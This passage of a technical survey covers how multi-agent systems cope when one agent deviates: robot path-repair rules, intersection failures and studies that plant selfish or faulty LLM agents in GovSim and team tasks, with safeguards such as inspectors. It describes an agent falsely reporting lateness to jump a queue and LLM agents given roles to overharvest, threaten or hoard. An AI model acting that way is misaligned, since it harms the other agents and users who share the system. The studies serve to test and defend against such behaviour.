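| Response | Cost | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as planned | None if the late agent is in nobody's way, otherwise a collision or a blocked route | The plan has enough slack, or no other agent needs the same places |
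| Stop everyone | Every agent loses the full length of the stop | Stops are short and agents can halt safely |
| Adjust locally | Agents that meet the late one have to wait, and may hold up others | The planned routes are still usable |
| Plan afresh | Computing time, and possibly a worse plan | The stop is long or blocks a route |

### Carrying on or stopping everyone

Keeping the existing plan is right when no other robot is waiting for the late one. A new plan wouldn't help the late robot either if it is already on its best route, as in one case in *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*.

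Continuing with the original plan after a deviation can be disastrous where routes cross. In the two-robot example from Fioravantes and colleagues, a one-turn pause stranded one robot permanently. In their triangle example, cross traffic turned a one-turn pause into a two-turn delay. With longer routes and more cross traffic, the same pause can cause an arbitrarily long delay.

Stopping every robot avoids both outcomes. If one robot pauses for *d* turns and the other *n* − 1 pause with it, they can all resume the original plan, and the makespan rises by at most *d*. The other robots lose up to *d*(*n* − 1) robot-turns in total, or 999 for a one-turn stop among 1,000 robots. The order to stop also has to reach every robot in time.

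Fioravantes and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the last robot can still finish on time if only a few robots are made to wait, even on a map where no place has more than ten neighbours.

### Check Before Moving

The problem becomes much easier if the designer accepts the loss of one turn. Fioravantes and colleagues propose a rule called Check Before Moving, which needs no central planner. Every robot counts as on time until its first pause and as late from then on. Before each turn, the robots decide whether to pause, and each checks the place it is about to enter:

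- If the place will be free, the robot enters.
- If a late robot and an on-time robot are both due to enter, the late one goes first. The other waits one turn and then counts as late too.
- If an on-time robot finds that the robot ahead isn't moving, it also waits and counts as late.

In the two-robot example, robot B must pass through junction J to reach its exit, E. Robot A must pass through Q and park at J. B pauses in the first turn.

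| Turn | A, as planned | B, as planned | A, under the rule | B, under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | S | P | S | P |
| 1 | Q | J | Q | P (pauses) |
| 2 | J | E | Q (gives way) | J |
| 3 | J | E | J | E |

Both robots arrive by turn 3, one turn later than planned. If A had gone first in turn 2, B would never have reached its exit.

After one robot pauses for one turn, no robot ever has to wait twice. Two on-time robots can't collide because the original plan keeps them apart, and neither can two late robots, because each is where the plan had it one turn earlier. Conflicts can arise only between an on-time robot and a late one, and the on-time robot then waits one turn and becomes late too. The makespan therefore rises by at most one turn, and the triangle example finishes by turn 10 instead of turn 11. No rule can guarantee a smaller increase, since the robot that pauses may already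 need every turn of the schedule to reach its destination.

Fioravantes and colleagues prove this guarantee mathematically and report no experiments. It assumes that every robot obeys the rule and reports honestly whether it is late. It covers only pauses, so it doesn't apply to a robot that takes a wrong turn. They also don't explain how a pause passes back along a line of closely spaced robots. If the first stops, the second and third must stop in the same step, so the robots probably have to repeat the check until none of them changes its decision.

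To handle several pauses, Fioravantes and colleagues describe a version in which each robot counts the turns it has lost. As written, it gives priority to the robot that has lost fewer turns, which reverses the basic rule. In the two-robot example, A would again park in B's way, so priority should presumably go to the robot that has lost more. To cope with *k* one-turn pauses, robots would also have to check places up to *k* steps away, which Fioravantes and colleagues consider unrealistic.

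Their alternative is to put a counter at every place to record how many robots have been there. The plan gives each robot the count at which its turn comes, and the robot waits until the counter reaches that number and the place is free. After *k* one-turn pauses, the makespan rises by at most *k* turns. But this keeps the original order at every place, so a robot that breaks down for good blocks every robot due after it, and the system needs a new plan.

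### Inserting delays

Stopping everyone also limits the increase in makespan to one turn for each one-turn pause. Check Before Moving avoids delaying robots that never meet a late one, but an example in *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* shows that it can cause far more total delay than necessary.

A red robot starts late and is about to collide with a green one. If the green robot waits one turn, it will collide with a blue robot, and if the blue robot then waits one turn, it will collide with a column of 100 others. Check Before Moving would make the green robot, the blue robot and every robot in the column wait one turn, a total of 102 robot-turns. If the green robot waits two turns, it avoids the blue robot and the total is 2. But the first repair raises the makespan by at most one turn, while the second could raise it by two if the green robot is the last to finish.

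It is therefore easy to find a repair within one turn of the original makespan, but no comparable rule is known for total delay. The paper proves that, for some fixed percentage, finding a repair whose added delay is within that percentage of the minimum is NP-hard. The planner has to choose when each robot waits as well as for how long, because a robot that waits as soon as the planner foresees a collision may block a third robot.

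A planner can often find the best delays by keeping every robot on its original route. It then has far fewer possibilities to search, and a person who has approved the routes, for example for hazardous cargo, doesn't have to approve new ones. In the paper's tests, which used nine maps and up to 1,000 robots, one robot loses a single step. For the largest groups, an optimal search restricted to the original routes repaired between 33% and 97% of plans within three minutes, depending on the map. It added an average of 3 to 11 steps in the cases it solved, which may have been the easier ones. When the same search could also change routes, it repaired no more than 10% of plans.

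Two faster methods that accept imperfect plans found new routes more often. But on six of the nine maps, the first plan from each method added more than 1,000 steps on average, so stopping every agent for one step would have caused less delay.

The optimal search often fails when several robots are late at once. With 600 robots, it repaired 32% of plans within a minute when there were ten simultaneous delays, and none when there were 50. The faster methods repaired at least 95% in both cases when restricted to the original routes.

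### Planning afresh

Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Replan?*, tested how often a new plan is better than local adjustment. In 12,000 simulated runs with 5 to 25 robots, an obstacle blocked one place for a random length of time. The robots adjusted locally, each waiting at a crossing until those due before it had passed. The obstacle raised their total travel time by an average of 5.6%, from 348 to 368 robot-seconds. Half the runs lost less than 11 robot-seconds, but one in twenty lost more than 74.

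Computing a new optimal plan at a random moment had almost no benefit on average. Only about 7% of runs improved, although a few saved nearly 200 robot-seconds. Replanning occasionally made things worse, partly because the planner had no information about the obstacle's location and could send more robots towards it.

Zahrádka and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict when replanning would help. It triggered a new plan in 301 of 3,600 test runs and recovered 94.6% of the available savings. The robots' delays so far were the best predictors. But in the runs where replanning helped, even perfect choices would have recovered only 29% of the loss on average. Computing time made little difference here, though Zahrádka and colleagues warn that it may matter on much larger maps.

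A planner can also give only the late agent a new route and let the others wait. In *Precomputing Multi-Agent Path Replanning Using Temporal Flexibility*, Hanou, Kemmeren and colleagues (2026) calculate how long each agent can wait without delaying a third agent or changing the order of the others. They use this to find the latest time at which the late agent should still go first. In one simulation of 93 trains on the Dutch railways, the planner fitted in a rerouted Eurostar by holding two other trains for just over a minute each.

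This method works best when the plan already contains slack. In a maze with 50 agents, it produced 8% less total delay than a method that couldn't make other agents wait. The reduction rose to 34% when the original plan left at least eight steps between agents' visits to the same place. On a warehouse map, it made no clear improvement. In 27–47% of runs, depending on the setting, the method found no plan, so the system would have needed to replan for every agent.

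### A vehicle that fails inside an intersection

Stopping every agent is dangerous if they can't stop immediately. *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) studies an intersection without traffic lights, where each vehicle reserves the space and time it needs with a central manager. Vehicles pass so close to one another that they have to ignore what look like imminent collisions while crossing. To Dresner and Stone's knowledge, this was the first study of how such a system affects safety.

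In each simulation, one vehicle stopped abruptly at a random point in the intersection, and any vehicle that hit it also stopped and became an obstacle. Five vehicles arrived per second with three lanes in each direction, and ten with six lanes, so the results don't separate the effect of lanes from the effect of traffic. The table shows the average number of other vehicles that crashed within a minute when all vehicles were autonomous.

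| Response | 3 lanes | 6 lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as planned | 26.9 | 89.9 |
| Refuse new reservations, but no vehicle receives a warning | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Refuse new reservations, and 60% of vehicles receive a warning | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Refuse new reservations, and every vehicle receives a warning | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Refusing new reservations prevented most of the crashes. The warning also kept out vehicles that already had reservations and made those inside watch for obstacles. The vehicles inside kept going and braked only if they expected a collision. Dresner and Stone did not order every vehicle to stop, because a vehicle that would otherwise have cleared the intersection could then become another obstacle.

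In the simulations, the manager learns of the failure immediately, and the only failure tested is a vehicle stopping dead. In a later paper, *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, by Au, Fok and colleagues, the manager plans escape manoeuvres before a vehicle enters. It does this for a list of common failures, such as a burst tyre, and reserves space for the manoeuvres. If it can't find a safe escape for every failure on the list, the vehicle has to wait outside. Au and colleagues tested this with only two small robots, and did not measure how much traffic the extra space displaces.

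Arizona State University's *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* describes a 2020 system that uses cameras to detect any vehicle that strays too far from its expected path, whatever the reason. It also spaces vehicles far enough apart to allow for sudden braking or acceleration. Of the 500 faults researchers injected into 20 hours of simulated traffic, 110 could have caused accidents, but no vehicles collided. This is the university's own account, and it doesn't include how many fewer vehicles could cross because of the wider spacing.

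### When the repair rewards the late agent

A repair that lets a late agent keep its place passes part of the delay on to others. Suppose five robots are due to cross a junction in turns 1 to 5, and the first pauses for one turn at a spot where the others can overtake it. If the robots keep their order, all five cross one turn late. If the other four go first, they are on time and the late robot crosses in turn 6, five turns late. The total delay is 5 robot-turns either way, but the robot that paused bears all of it only if the others go first.

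If pausing is worth 3 points to that robot and each turn of delay subtracts 1, the robot gains 2 overall by pausing when it keeps its place and loses 2 when it goes to the back. Sending every late robot to the back would remove the incentive to pause, but it would penalize a robot with a jammed wheel just as heavily. In the two-robot example, it would also leave the late robot stranded.

A robot can also exploit Check Before Moving by pretending to be late. Suppose robot C is due at a junction in turn 3, and robot D should wait for it and cross in turn 4. D skips its wait, arrives in turn 3 and reports that it is late. C is on time, so it has to give way. D gains a turn and C loses one, which may also delay the robots behind C. This breaks the honesty assumption, so the one-turn guarantee no longer applies.

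The simplest fix is to check each claim against the timetable. D isn't due until turn 4, so it can't be late in turn 3. The counters proposed by Fioravantes and colleagues would also stop D, because D can't enter until C has been through. Cameras like those in the Arizona system could check where each vehicle is without relying on the vehicle's own report. None of these checks deters a robot that really does stop because it gains by stopping.

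A designer can limit the harm from real stops by capping how long a late agent keeps its priority. The tipping points that Hanou and colleagues calculate could serve as caps. On the line between The Hague and Leiden, Dutch railways already hold regular trains for up to seven minutes to let another train go first. A defector that knows the cap can still stop repeatedly for slightly less time, so the designer may also need to limit how many times an agent can use its priority.

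Charging the late robot for the delay to the others deals with the incentive more directly, and the planner can still choose whichever order does the least harm. In the five-robot example, a robot that keeps its place would pay 4, leaving it with the same net loss of 2 as if it had gone to the back. But the charge should be based on a sensible repair. Otherwise, the red robot in the earlier example could have to pay for 102 robot-turns of delay when a better repair would have caused only 2.

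False alarms create a similar problem at intersections. Dresner and Stone propose a coded warning signal so that nobody can imitate the manager's broadcast, but a vehicle could still close the intersection to everyone else by sending the manager a false report of a crash. Waiting for cameras to confirm every report would delay the closure when the crash is real. It is probably safer to close the intersection at once, check the cameras afterwards, and penalise the owner of any vehicle that sent a false report.

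## Testing the system with one deviating agent

Limits, charges, alarms, penalties and repairs all rest on assumptions about how agents will behave. A designer can check those assumptions by planting an agent that deviates on purpose. The test extends the two-run comparison that measures external cost:

1. Run the system with every agent following the plan, and confirm that the plan works.
2. Replace one agent with an agent that deviates in a known way. Keep everything else the same, including the other agents' models and instructions.
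3. Check the logs to confirm that the planted agent really deviated.
4. Record the other agents' total loss, the largest loss to any one of them, and the deviator's own gain as separate figures.
5. Repeat both runs at several levels of load, from light use to just below capacity.
6. Repeat all of this with each safeguard switched on, first alone and then in combination.

The last step includes runs in which no agent deviates, because a safeguard can also slow agents that comply. Suppose, as in the earlier queue example, that a server handles ten requests a second and one agent that should send nothing sends one a second. A safeguard blocks the extra requests, but checking every request cuts the server's capacity to 9.5 a second.

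| Others' load | Safeguard | Mean delay, no deviator | Mean delay with deviator | External cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | off | 0.17 s | 0.20 s | 0.13 |
| 4 | on | 0.18 s | 0.18 s | 0 |
| 8 | off | 0.50 s | 1.00 s | 4 |
| 8 | on | 0.67 s | 0.67 s | 0 |
| 9 | off | 1.00 s | keeps growing | no limit |
| 9 | on | 2.00 s | 2.00 s | 0 |

The safeguard works perfectly at every load if measured only by external cost. But at load 8 it adds 1.33 request-seconds of delay per second even when no agent deviates, which is a third of the harm a deviator would do without it. It therefore reduces total delay only if an agent deviates more than a third of the time. At load 4, the threshold is about 45%. At load 9, the safeguard doubles the ordinary delay but prevents a queue that would otherwise grow throughout the deviation.

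Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, so a designer needs many runs for each row of such a table. If a system passes all five of its test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Fifty runs without a failure would lower that limit to about 6%.

### GovSim and its selfish newcomer

GovSim is a common setting for tests of this kind. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* to find out whether language-model agents can manage a shared resource together. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, they choose their catches privately and simultaneously. The simulation then reveals every catch, and the agents can discuss what happened. The remaining fish double, as in the earlier renewable pool, so from a full lake each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. But if fewer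 than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses permanently. A run lasts up to twelve months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and for factories polluting a river.

GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models in the original tests, sustained the resource for twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Smaller models such as Llama 3 8B exhausted it in the first month every time. Overuse rose by about 22% when the agents couldn't talk to one another.

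The resource lasted four months longer on average when the agents received a reminder that it would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues intended this to prompt a kind of moral reasoning, in which an agent asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also included the sustainable amount, and that information alone may have helped.

In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months before a fifth joins them. The newcomer has instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare, and it hasn't seen how the group behaved before it arrived. The share of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8.

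Each of the three versions was run five times, so the first drop is from eight of 15 runs to five, which could easily happen by chance. The drop in the average harvest is larger, but it doesn't cleanly measure the harm to the original four agents because the average includes the newcomer. The newcomer can harvest for only nine of the twelve months, while the comparison runs had five agents from the start. A fairer comparison would add a newcomer without a selfish goal in the same month.

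In one run, the planted newcomer took a large amount in its first month, then cut back after talking with the others. This was good for the group, but it meant the newcomer was no longer deviating. To measure the harm from a persistent defector, a tester would have to stop it from adapting.

Later work shows how much the result depends on what the agents do without a planted defector. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of one Qwen model that couldn't communicate, and changed only the instructions on how to reason. On average, the resource lasted 16% of the twelve rounds with the worst instructions and 85% with the best. Several of the weaker methods had each agent predict what the others would do. According to Yuan and colleagues, an agent that expected the others to harvest took this as a reason to harvest first. In the best method, each agent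 used its own role and their shared situation to work out how to divide the resource.

Even with the best instructions, the lake in GovSim lasted 99% of the rounds, compared with 72% for the pasture and about 85% for the river, although all three use the same arithmetic. A GovSim result may therefore not hold even when the same problem is described differently, so a designer should test agents with the instructions and wording they will be given in use.

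### One uncooperative agent in four

*The Subtle Art of Defection* comes closer to the procedure above. Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran GovSim with four cooperative agents, then gave one an uncooperative role. They used six such roles, including taking more than a fair share, making threats and hoarding out of fear that others would hoard. The table shows results for four cooperative agents, then for groups with one uncooperative agent, averaged over the six roles.

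| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% → 20% | 12.0 → 6.0 | 120.0 → 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 0% | 12.0 → 5.2 | 120.0 → 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% → 0% | 10.0 → 3.5 | 58.0 → 32.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% → 20% | 6.7 → 4.6 | 62.3 → 20.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% → 0% | 8.0 → 2.0 | 51.4 → 22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% → 0% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 20.0 → 20.0 |

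The two GPT models provide the clearest evidence because only they had a stable baseline. With Mistral Large, for example, the pool already failed in two-thirds of runs when every agent cooperated, so the further drop in survival is weak evidence of the defector's effect.

The gain is an average over all four agents, including the defector, so the table doesn't show the external cost. A rough estimate is possible for GPT-5-mini, because Kulshreshtha and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same. It rose from 0 to 0.2. If the three cooperative agents all did equally well, then

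3 × (defector's gain − gain of each other agent) / (4 × total gain) = 0.2

The total gain is four times 55.1, or about 220, which gives the defector about 99 units and the others about 40 each. Each would otherwise have had 120, so the others lost about 240 units between them and the defector about 21. The true figures could differ a good deal, since the estimate combines averages over several runs and roles. But it suggests that the defector usually hurt itself too, like the agent that took 15 units a month from the renewable pool.

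Averaging over the roles also hides large differences between them. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, the pool collapsed fastest when the defector was openly greedy or rushed to take resources before the others. It lasted longest when the defector punished overuse, because that agent took more only after another had exceeded the limit. For a designer who expects one kind of deviation, the result for that kind is more useful than the average.

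Kulshreshtha and colleagues also combine five measures into a single health score. For Mistral-7B, the score fell from 64 to 40 when a defector was added, although the pool lasted one round and the average gain was 20 with or without the defector. The score fell because inequality and overuse increased. Reporting the five measures separately would make it easier to see that the defector probably took a larger share of the same harvest.

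The defector followed a scripted role, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would choose to defect. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tested no safeguards, which they list as a limitation.

### Faulty agents and faulty messages

The harm one agent can do also depends on how its team is organised, but two studies reached different conclusions about which structure is safest. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two for each of three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. In a hierarchical team, one agent directs or judges others that also talk among themselves. The teams wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts while one member made errors.

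Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied teams of working agents whose messages arrived late, incomplete, altered or not at all. They tested three team structures with three newer models on 100 tasks, including software repairs, website administration and office work. The two studies use different measures, so only their rankings of the structures can be compared.

| Structure | Fall in score out of 100 with a faulty agent | Tasks completed despite a faulty message |
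|---|---|---|
| Linear | 23.7 points | 3.3% |
| Flat | 10.5 points | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | 5.5 points | 3.2% |

The studies disagree partly because they label team structures differently. In the older study's hierarchies, several agents work on the same subtask, and the agent above them compares their answers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the small loss to this comparison, since the agent at the top can discard a bad answer. The newer study's hierarchy has only one worker, which reports to a supervisor over a single path, so the supervisor has no other answer to use if the message is lost. Zhou and colleagues use "flat" for a linear team with a second path, which carries the worker's results directly to the final decision-maker.

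Duplicate message paths protect against lost messages, and duplicate workers protect against a faulty agent. Suppose a worker is wrong 10% of the time and a message is lost 10% of the time, with all failures independent. Sending the worker's answer over two paths cuts the chance of losing it from 10% to 1%, but doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. Having three workers vote cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 2.8% if every vote arrives.

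The second path also helps only if it branches off before the fault occurs. When the message carrying the worker's results was lost, Zhou and colleagues' flat team completed about 66 percentage points more tasks than the other two structures. When the fault came earlier, before the worker had results to send, the difference was less than one point. Five of the six kinds of fault behind the 53% figure affected the message carrying the results, so a mix with more early faults would have produced a smaller gap.

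The hierarchy's good result in the older study has a similar limit, because the faulty agent in both hierarchical systems was a subordinate. Huang, Zhou and colleagues did test faulty agents that assign work, in one flat and one linear system. On coding tasks, the flat team scored 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. The linear team scored 22.0 and 26.8, respectively. A hierarchy might do much worse if the agent at the top deviated, so a tester should put a deviating agent in each role in turn.

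Zhou and colleagues also have a good way to deal with weak baselines like those in GovSim. They pair each run that has a fault with a clean run of the same task, and count losses only where the clean run succeeded:

loss = runs that fail with the fault but succeed without it / runs that succeed without it

By this measure, the linear and hierarchical teams lost about 97% of the tasks they could otherwise complete, and the flat team lost between 37% and 62%, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 of 16,200 planned faults because those runs ended before the fault could occur and so did not test its effect.

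A tester also can't rely on alarms to show when a fault has done harm. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived readable but missing some of its content.

Both studies measure whether a team completes a joint task. No agent gains by failing, and the agents don't compete for a scarce resource. The results can help a designer decide where a plan needs backup, but the designer still has to measure external cost and private gain separately.

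### Comparing safeguards under the same faults

Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested safeguards with and without a faulty agent, a comparison that *The Subtle Art of Defection* lacks. One safeguard is an instruction to every agent to question the work it receives. The other is an inspector, an extra agent that checks and corrects all messages. The table shows one linear team's scores on coding tasks.

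| | No safeguard | Agents question each other | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Agent with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Agent with errors added to its messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Either safeguard recovers most of the loss, and using both recovers 96% of it when the agent has faulty instructions. When no agent is faulty, the safeguards barely reduce the team's accuracy (top row). But the inspector could slow the team down, because every message has to pass through it. Cursor removed a similar reviewing agent because it had become a bottleneck. A tester should therefore record the time and computing power a safeguard uses as well as the team's accuracy.

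Zhou and colleagues found that two kinds of safeguard fixed different failures. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9% of 106 failures. Checking messages for the required evidence, and fetching it again if it was missing, fixed the remaining 32.1%. Testing either safeguard against only one kind of fault could therefore make it look useless or perfect.

The repairs needed one sound source of information. In a linear team, the safeguards rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery of the results, but none when it also affected every later attempt. A test should therefore include a deviation that continues after the safeguards respond, since a defector may not stop after one attempt.

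In runs without faults, fetching evidence again only when a check failed used 13–15% fewer web requests than fetching it again every time, with no loss of accuracy. On a shared set of faulty runs, changing the structure by adding the second path repaired 19–27% of failures, while switching models repaired at most 4.5%.

### Tests with hundreds of agents

A system that works with four agents may fail with hundreds. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tests large groups with less compute by having models write each strategy once, first in words and then as a program, instead of making a new decision every round. The researchers collected 9,216 strategies from three models, half written under instructions to serve the group and half under instructions to serve the agent itself. They mixed the two kinds in different proportions in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents, which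 played three games for 20 rounds each.

In the shared-pool game, groups of four using Gemini's strategies did well with any mix of selfish and group-minded agents. But in groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only about half of the best possible result, even when all of them came from instructions to serve the group. Claude's and GPT's strategies did well at every group size when all were group-minded, but did worse in larger groups when most were selfish. A designer who tested Gemini's strategies only in small groups would have missed that they fail in large ones even without selfish agents.

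The instructions also did not reliably predict what agents did. Depending on the model and game, the selfish strategies cooperated in 8–28% of the situations the researchers checked, and the group-minded ones in 33–91%. Counting the agents with selfish instructions would therefore misstate the number of deviators, which is another reason to check actions in the logs.

A further experiment let users copy the setups of agents that earned more. In groups of 64, selfish setups took over in all three games, and the group's result fell to between 4% and 23%, where 0% is the worst possible outcome and 100% is the best. In groups of four, it stayed between 57% and 91%. If an agent earns more by deviating, other users may copy its setup, and a test limited to one deviator won't show this.

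These strategies can respond to events, but their rules are fixed. Each agent can only cooperate or defect, and can't communicate with the others. It sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. The tests therefore suit anonymous users of a shared service better than a team that can negotiate or exclude a member.

### What a good result would look like

Testing should let a designer make a specific claim about the system. For a doorway or a junction, the claim might be that when one robot deviates at up to 90% of capacity, no other robot is more than two turns late, the deviator gains nothing after charges, and the safeguards slow ordinary runs by less than 1%. Acceptable numbers will vary by system. The claim should also include the load at which it stops being true, because a server can have plenty of spare capacity at load 4 and none at load 9.

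None of the studies in this section supports a claim like this for a working system. GovSim and the games with hundreds of agents use invented resources. The tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study are more realistic, but the faults are accidental rather than attempts to gain at others' expense. A designer can get closer to real conditions by recording a day's requests, replaying them in a copy of the system, and changing only one agent's requests. A replay can't show how the other agents would have reacted, so some runs need live agents.

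Tests with several deviators are rarer than tests with one. Kulshreshtha and colleagues planted one deviator at a time, as did Huang, Zhou and colleagues. The experiments with hundreds of agents include many selfish strategies at once, but only in simple games. Because the harms can compound or overlap, a tester should add deviators one by one and record the total harm after each addition. Some runs should use deviators built on the same model, since such agents may all deviate at the same moment.

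Tests also need to compare safeguards under equal load, measured by the number of requests agents make rather than the number the system accepts. Both studies of team structure compared safeguards under the same faults, but neither varied the demand on a shared resource. Suppose compliant agents send a server eight requests a second and a quota wrongly refuses a tenth of them. The mean delay of accepted requests falls from 0.50 to 0.36 seconds, so the quota appears to make the server faster even though it blocks 0.8 legitimate requests a second. A fair comparison counts each wrongful refusal as a loss to the agent that made the request.
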